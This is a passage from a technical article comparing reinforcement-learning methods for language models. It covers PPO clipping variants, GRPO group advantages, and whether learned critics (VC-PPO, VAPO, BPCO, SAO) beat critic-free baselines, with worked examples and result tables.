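The ordinary clip needs only two log-probabilities per token, and the training code already has both. The basic version of DPPO needs no more than that, and CFPO changes one line, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine which limit to use. Tuning is the greater difficulty, because a new limit has a threshold on an unfamiliar scale. BandPO's results on the 3-billion-parameter model show that a poor choice of threshold can cancel the gain.

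A better limit can also help only if tokens' ratios reach it. Ahmadian and colleagues found that they rarely do when training takes few steps on fresh samples, but the gains from EPIC came with eight steps per batch. Even in harder conditions, a limit isn't always needed. Yao and colleagues trained without one in six setups, and accuracy dropped during training in three of them. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 25% to 17%.

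Developers of large models haven't agreed on a replacement. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, also from 2026, still clip each token's ratio. Adjusting the ordinary clip may also provide much of the benefit. In the *EPIC* comparison, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 accounted for 6.8 points of the 10.7-point gap between GRPO and EPIC.

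## Is a learned value function worth its cost?

In preference training, a simple average of past rewards has done about as well as a learned critic. On long tasks with checkable answers, critics have often done better, but only after researchers changed the critics' training.

A critic uses a lot of memory mainly because it has to be trained. A common setup with 16-bit weights and Adam needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A critic with 6.7 billion parameters therefore needs about 107 gigabytes, eight times as much as a frozen reward model of the same size. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training. The critic's mistakes also introduce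 errors into the advantages.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. According to the paper, GRPO drops the critic because it is large and because accurate values are hard to predict at every token when only the last token gets a score.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses from the old policy. If response $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, every token $t$ in it has the advantage

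$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

These advantages go into the same clipped objective as in PPO. The original version averages the objective within each response first and then over the group. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the objective, where each token costs

$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right].$$

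This quantity is never negative. In the example of the Australian capital, the probability of "Sydney" fell from 0.6 to 0.4, which produced a small bonus under PPO's penalty. Here the same change produces a penalty of $0.095\beta$.

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the second response has 200 tokens and is correct until an error at token 150, all 200 tokens still get an advantage of −1, so training makes the correct steps less likely along with the error.

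With an accurate critic, the slip and the tokens before it could get different advantages. The critic might predict 0.5 at the start, 0.8 just before the slip and 0.1 just after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the slip gets an advantage of −0.7, while the advantages of the tokens before it add up to +0.3.

With GRPO, the policy learns nothing about the task from a group with equal scores. If all four responses score 1, or all four score 0, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. When the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all four responses get the same score in 66% of groups. With 16 responses this falls to 19%, but sampling then takes four times as much compute per prompt. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO for this kind of comparison.

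The original GRPO experiment, in *DeepSeekMath*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question. It made only one update per batch, so the clip that GRPO takes from PPO had no effect. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that end at or after it. This version can assign different credit to different steps without a critic, but it needs a reward model that can score unfinished solutions.

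### Why critics fail on long reasoning

PPO with an ordinary critic can fail badly when responses are long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. They used settings common in preference training, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy dropped. They attribute this to the critic's poor initial predictions and to the final reward's signal fading as it is passed back to earlier tokens.

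The first predictions are poor because the reward model's outputs at early tokens tend to be too low. Suppose the correct prediction is 0 throughout a 1,000-token response, but the critic's predictions rise steadily from −3 to 0. Every token then has a temporal-difference error of about +0.003, although none of them raised the expected reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$, these errors add up to an advantage of about 0.06 for most tokens, shrinking to 0.003 at the end. Yuan and colleagues observed this kind of bias toward earlier tokens and attribute the shorter responses to it.

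The incentive to stop early appears even stronger under the formula. If the response ends at token 200 with a score of 0, where the critic predicted −2.4, the ending token gets an advantage of 2.4, compared with only 0.06 for continuing.

The reward fades because of the weights in GAE. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out that the error containing the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ at a distance of 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the weight is practically zero. The usual return targets use the same weights, so the critic learns its predictions for early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions for later ones. Its initial errors can therefore last a long time.

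### Training the critic first

Yuan and colleagues address both problems with value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before PPO begins, they train the critic with $\lambda = 1$ to predict the final scores of responses generated by a fixed policy. During PPO, they keep $\lambda = 1$ for the critic but use $\lambda = 0.95$ to compute the policy's advantages. They reason that training with a squared-error loss works fairly well even when the targets are noisy, whereas noisy advantages directly disturb the policy.

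With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems and VC-PPO scored 41.9% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99, its best setting. A policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 gave 41.3%, 0.9 gave 34.3% and 1 gave 29.4%. Yuan and colleagues also cite a larger improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% is for VC-PPO with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was higher with a critic pretrained for 100 steps (30.1%) than with one pretrained for 50 (20.6%) or 150 (25.1%). Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps of pretraining overfitted the critic.

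They also argue that the policy can use a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ without adding bias. This is true of the prediction that PPO subtracts from the return, because that prediction depends only on the text so far. But when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimated return also contains the critic's later predictions. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) explain in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that errors in those later predictions bias the advantages.

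### A lambda that depends on length

VAPO, a training recipe that builds on VC-PPO, keeps the pretraining and the separate lambdas. It also sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

Yue and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes $\lambda$ 0.9 for a 200-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. Each advantage then depends mainly on the errors in roughly the next 5% of the response, whatever its length.

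This gives the final reward a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of a long response, or two in a billion at $\alpha = 0.05$. Early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which may be why its pretraining matters so much in the results. Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time from the recipe and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

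| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without the length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without the higher upper clip limit | 46% |
| Without averaging by token | 53% |
| Without an extra loss on correct responses | 54% |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55% |
| Plain PPO | 5% |

The individual drops add up to 123 points, over twice the 55-point gain over plain PPO, so the changes depend on one another and we can't use the table to divide the gain among them. VAPO also samples 16 responses per prompt, so it has the overhead of a critic without reducing repeated sampling.

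### Bounded predictions and raw advantages

Qi and colleagues tried to make a critic reliable with only one response per prompt. They developed their recipe, BPCO, step by step on the same kind of test as the DPPO experiments, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 problems the model could already solve.

PPO collapsed in this test even at $\lambda = 1$, where later predictions don't enter the advantages. Replacing its ratio clip with DPPO's limit on the change in probability made training stable, so the critic wasn't the only cause of the instability. Training became unstable again when $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.99. Qi and colleagues kept that setting as a stress test and then changed the critic.

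An ordinary critic can predict a value of 3 even when every reward is 0 or 1. BPCO passes the critic's raw output $z$ through an arctangent, which keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

When rewards range from 0 to 1, a raw output of 5 becomes a prediction of 0.94. This change allowed the training reward to approach 1.

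The next change was to train the critic on the final reward alone, as in VC-PPO. This also corrected a misleading diagnostic, explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one no better than a constant prediction, and negative for a worse one. Under the old targets, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was unstable, because the critic was matching targets made largely from its own predictions.

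Qi and colleagues then stopped whitening the advantages, because whitening amplifies noise once the advantages become small. This left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on unseen AIME problems. The recipe also uses VAPO's formula for $\lambda$, but with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token of a long response.

Because the critic is needed only during training, it can also receive information that the policy doesn't, such as the reference answer. The extra information sped up learning on the 1,460 problems, but accuracy on unseen problems peaked earlier and then fell. With about 40,300 problems, it improved both training and AIME accuracy.

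The larger tests compared BPCO with a group-based method that sampled 16 responses per prompt. Both methods used DPPO and the same total number of responses, so BPCO covered 16 times as many prompts. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the larger set of problems. It also did better with one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about equally well with another. The comparisons are useful because they hold the limit on updates constant, but matching the number of responses doesn't account for the critic's additional computation and memory. BPCO also requires a known range of rewards.

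### Comparisons with and without a critic

In preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues came closest to isolating the critic's effect. They compared Vanilla PG, which has a critic, with REINFORCE, which uses a running average of rewards instead.

Two more comparisons concern mathematics and tool use. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python or edit software during a response. Their method, SAO, uses one response per prompt and a pretrained critic. They update the critic twice for every policy update and keep its attention layers frozen. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAO without pretraining the critic, because the pretrained one wasn't publicly available. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps.

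| Training | Source | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences: summaries, Pythia | Ahmadian and colleagues | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Preferences: dialogue, Pythia | Ahmadian and colleagues | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Preferences: dialogue, Llama | Ahmadian and colleagues | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Checkable: mathematics, 8,000 tokens | Yuan and colleagues | 35.8% | 41.9% |
| Checkable: mathematics, 16,000 tokens | Yuan and colleagues | 38.9% | 48.8% |
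| Checkable: mathematics | Yue and colleagues | 50% | 60% |
| Checkable: mathematics with Python | Hou and colleagues | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Checkable: software repair | Hou and colleagues | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| Checkable: mathematics, no tools | Bai and colleagues | 1.7 points ahead | |
| Checkable: mathematics with Python | Bai and colleagues | | 1.4 points ahead |

The preference rows show the share of comparisons each method won, and the other rows show accuracy. The method without a critic is DAPO in the comparison by Yue and colleagues and GRPO in the other checkable rows.

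#### Preference training

The critic did no better than a running average in any of the three preference comparisons. The responses were short, and the reward model gave each one a graded score, so there was less need to work out which tokens contributed to the score. A better-trained critic might still help.

An older comparison favored PPO, but over a very different alternative. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses that people or models have already compared. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$ above its value under the reference model. The loss for one pair is

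$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\left[d(y^+) - d(y^-)\right]\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Minimizing it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO therefore needs no critic, separate reward model or new responses.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets. PPO had the higher overall score on all five, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset, collected on the Chatbot Arena website, for which PPO scored 79.4 in safety and DPO 67.3. PPO may have done better because it learned from fresh responses or used a reward model, so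 the comparison is weak evidence of whether the critic helped.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, show that value learning can also train the policy directly. Their method predicts the value of each possible token as

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s),$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Fitting $Q$ to the observed returns by squared error changes the policy as well, because the policy is part of $Q$. On summarization and dialogue with one-billion-parameter models, the method optimized the penalized reward about as well as PPO, and a language-model judge preferred its responses. The value function was only a new output layer on the policy network, so it added very little memory. The experiments compared it with PPO and not with a method that has no value function.

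Qi and colleagues tested BPCO on open-ended prompts, where another language model scored each response against a list of criteria. BPCO learned faster than the group-based method, which eventually reached a comparable score. Training with an unbounded critic and whitened advantages ended with a slightly lower score. These tasks are closer to preference training than mathematics is, but the scoring model had explicit criteria for every prompt.

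#### Checkable answers

The results with pretrained critics are more favorable, with leads of 2.8 to 10 points in the table. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the critic's contribution, because VAPO also had the extra loss on correct responses. Without that loss, the lead was 4 points. The VC-PPO and VAPO experiments also come from the same company, ByteDance, and share several authors.

The benefit depends on how the critic is trained. When Hou and colleagues trained all of the critic's weights instead of freezing the attention layers, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, below GRPO's 93.5%. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the same version scored 74.5%, still above GRPO's 70.8%.

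Bai and colleagues tested a critic with little preparation, which started from the policy's weights and trained for ten steps before the policy's first update. Its explained variance was then about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use, so its predictions were much worse than a constant. By step 100, GRPO led by 9.9 points on mathematics and 6.0 on tool use.

The critic's explained variance rose to zero after about 30 steps on mathematics and 36 on tool use, and GRPO's lead later shrank or disappeared. But on mathematics, the critic-based run fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive, so poor early predictions can't fully explain the gap. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little within a single solution but can separate a good plan from a bad tool call in a longer interaction. Their final scores support this only weakly, because the test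 had 90 problems and the differences of 1.7 and 1.4 points amount to one or two problems.

Bai and colleagues propose Li²SAO, which starts with group-based advantages and switches to the critic once the critic's predictions are good enough. It matched or beat GRPO early in training and reached higher accuracy later.

### One response without a critic

When a model uses tools, some responses take much longer than others, and GRPO can't use any response in a group until the slowest one is finished. With a critic, developers can train on each response as soon as it arrives. A critic also works when a prompt can be tried only once, as in a live conversation.

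But a policy can also learn from one response per prompt without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average reward across a batch of many prompts from each response's reward. It also drops any response on which the policy has changed too much since generation, and gives the remaining responses equal weight regardless of length.

The batch average does not adjust for how hard each prompt is. If the average is 0.5, a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time gets an advantage of +0.5, although a perfect critic would give it only +0.1. This makes updates noisier, but a batch of 128 responses can cover 128 prompts instead of 32 prompts with four responses each. Hu and colleagues compared these two arrangements on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same loss and data, and accuracy differed by no more than 0.5 points.

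In a test with Python tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stopped using them within about 200 steps of GRPO training. With FlashREINFORCE, it still made 3.25 calls per response after 600 steps, and its average accuracy was 37.0%, against 30.3% with GRPO. The two methods used different losses as well as different baselines, so the baseline may not explain the gap.

Hou and colleagues had less success with another simple average. They subtracted the mean of the last eight rewards for the same prompt and reached 79.8% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 97.3% with a critic. Those eight rewards may date from much earlier in training, whereas a batch average reflects the recent policy. None of these experiments compared FlashREINFORCE with a well-trained critic, so they don't show which is better for tool use.

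### What developers of open models use

Published accounts of open models describe training both with and without a critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with GRPO and no critic, and Lambert lists DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, as another model trained with GRPO. Li, Wu and colleagues list Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld as using GSPO, which also works without a critic because it compares responses within a group.

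GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model from 2026, was trained with a critic. Hou and colleagues report that its training for tool use and other multi-step tasks included SAO. ByteDance also used VC-PPO to train an internal model, which scored 74 on AIME according to Yuan and colleagues.
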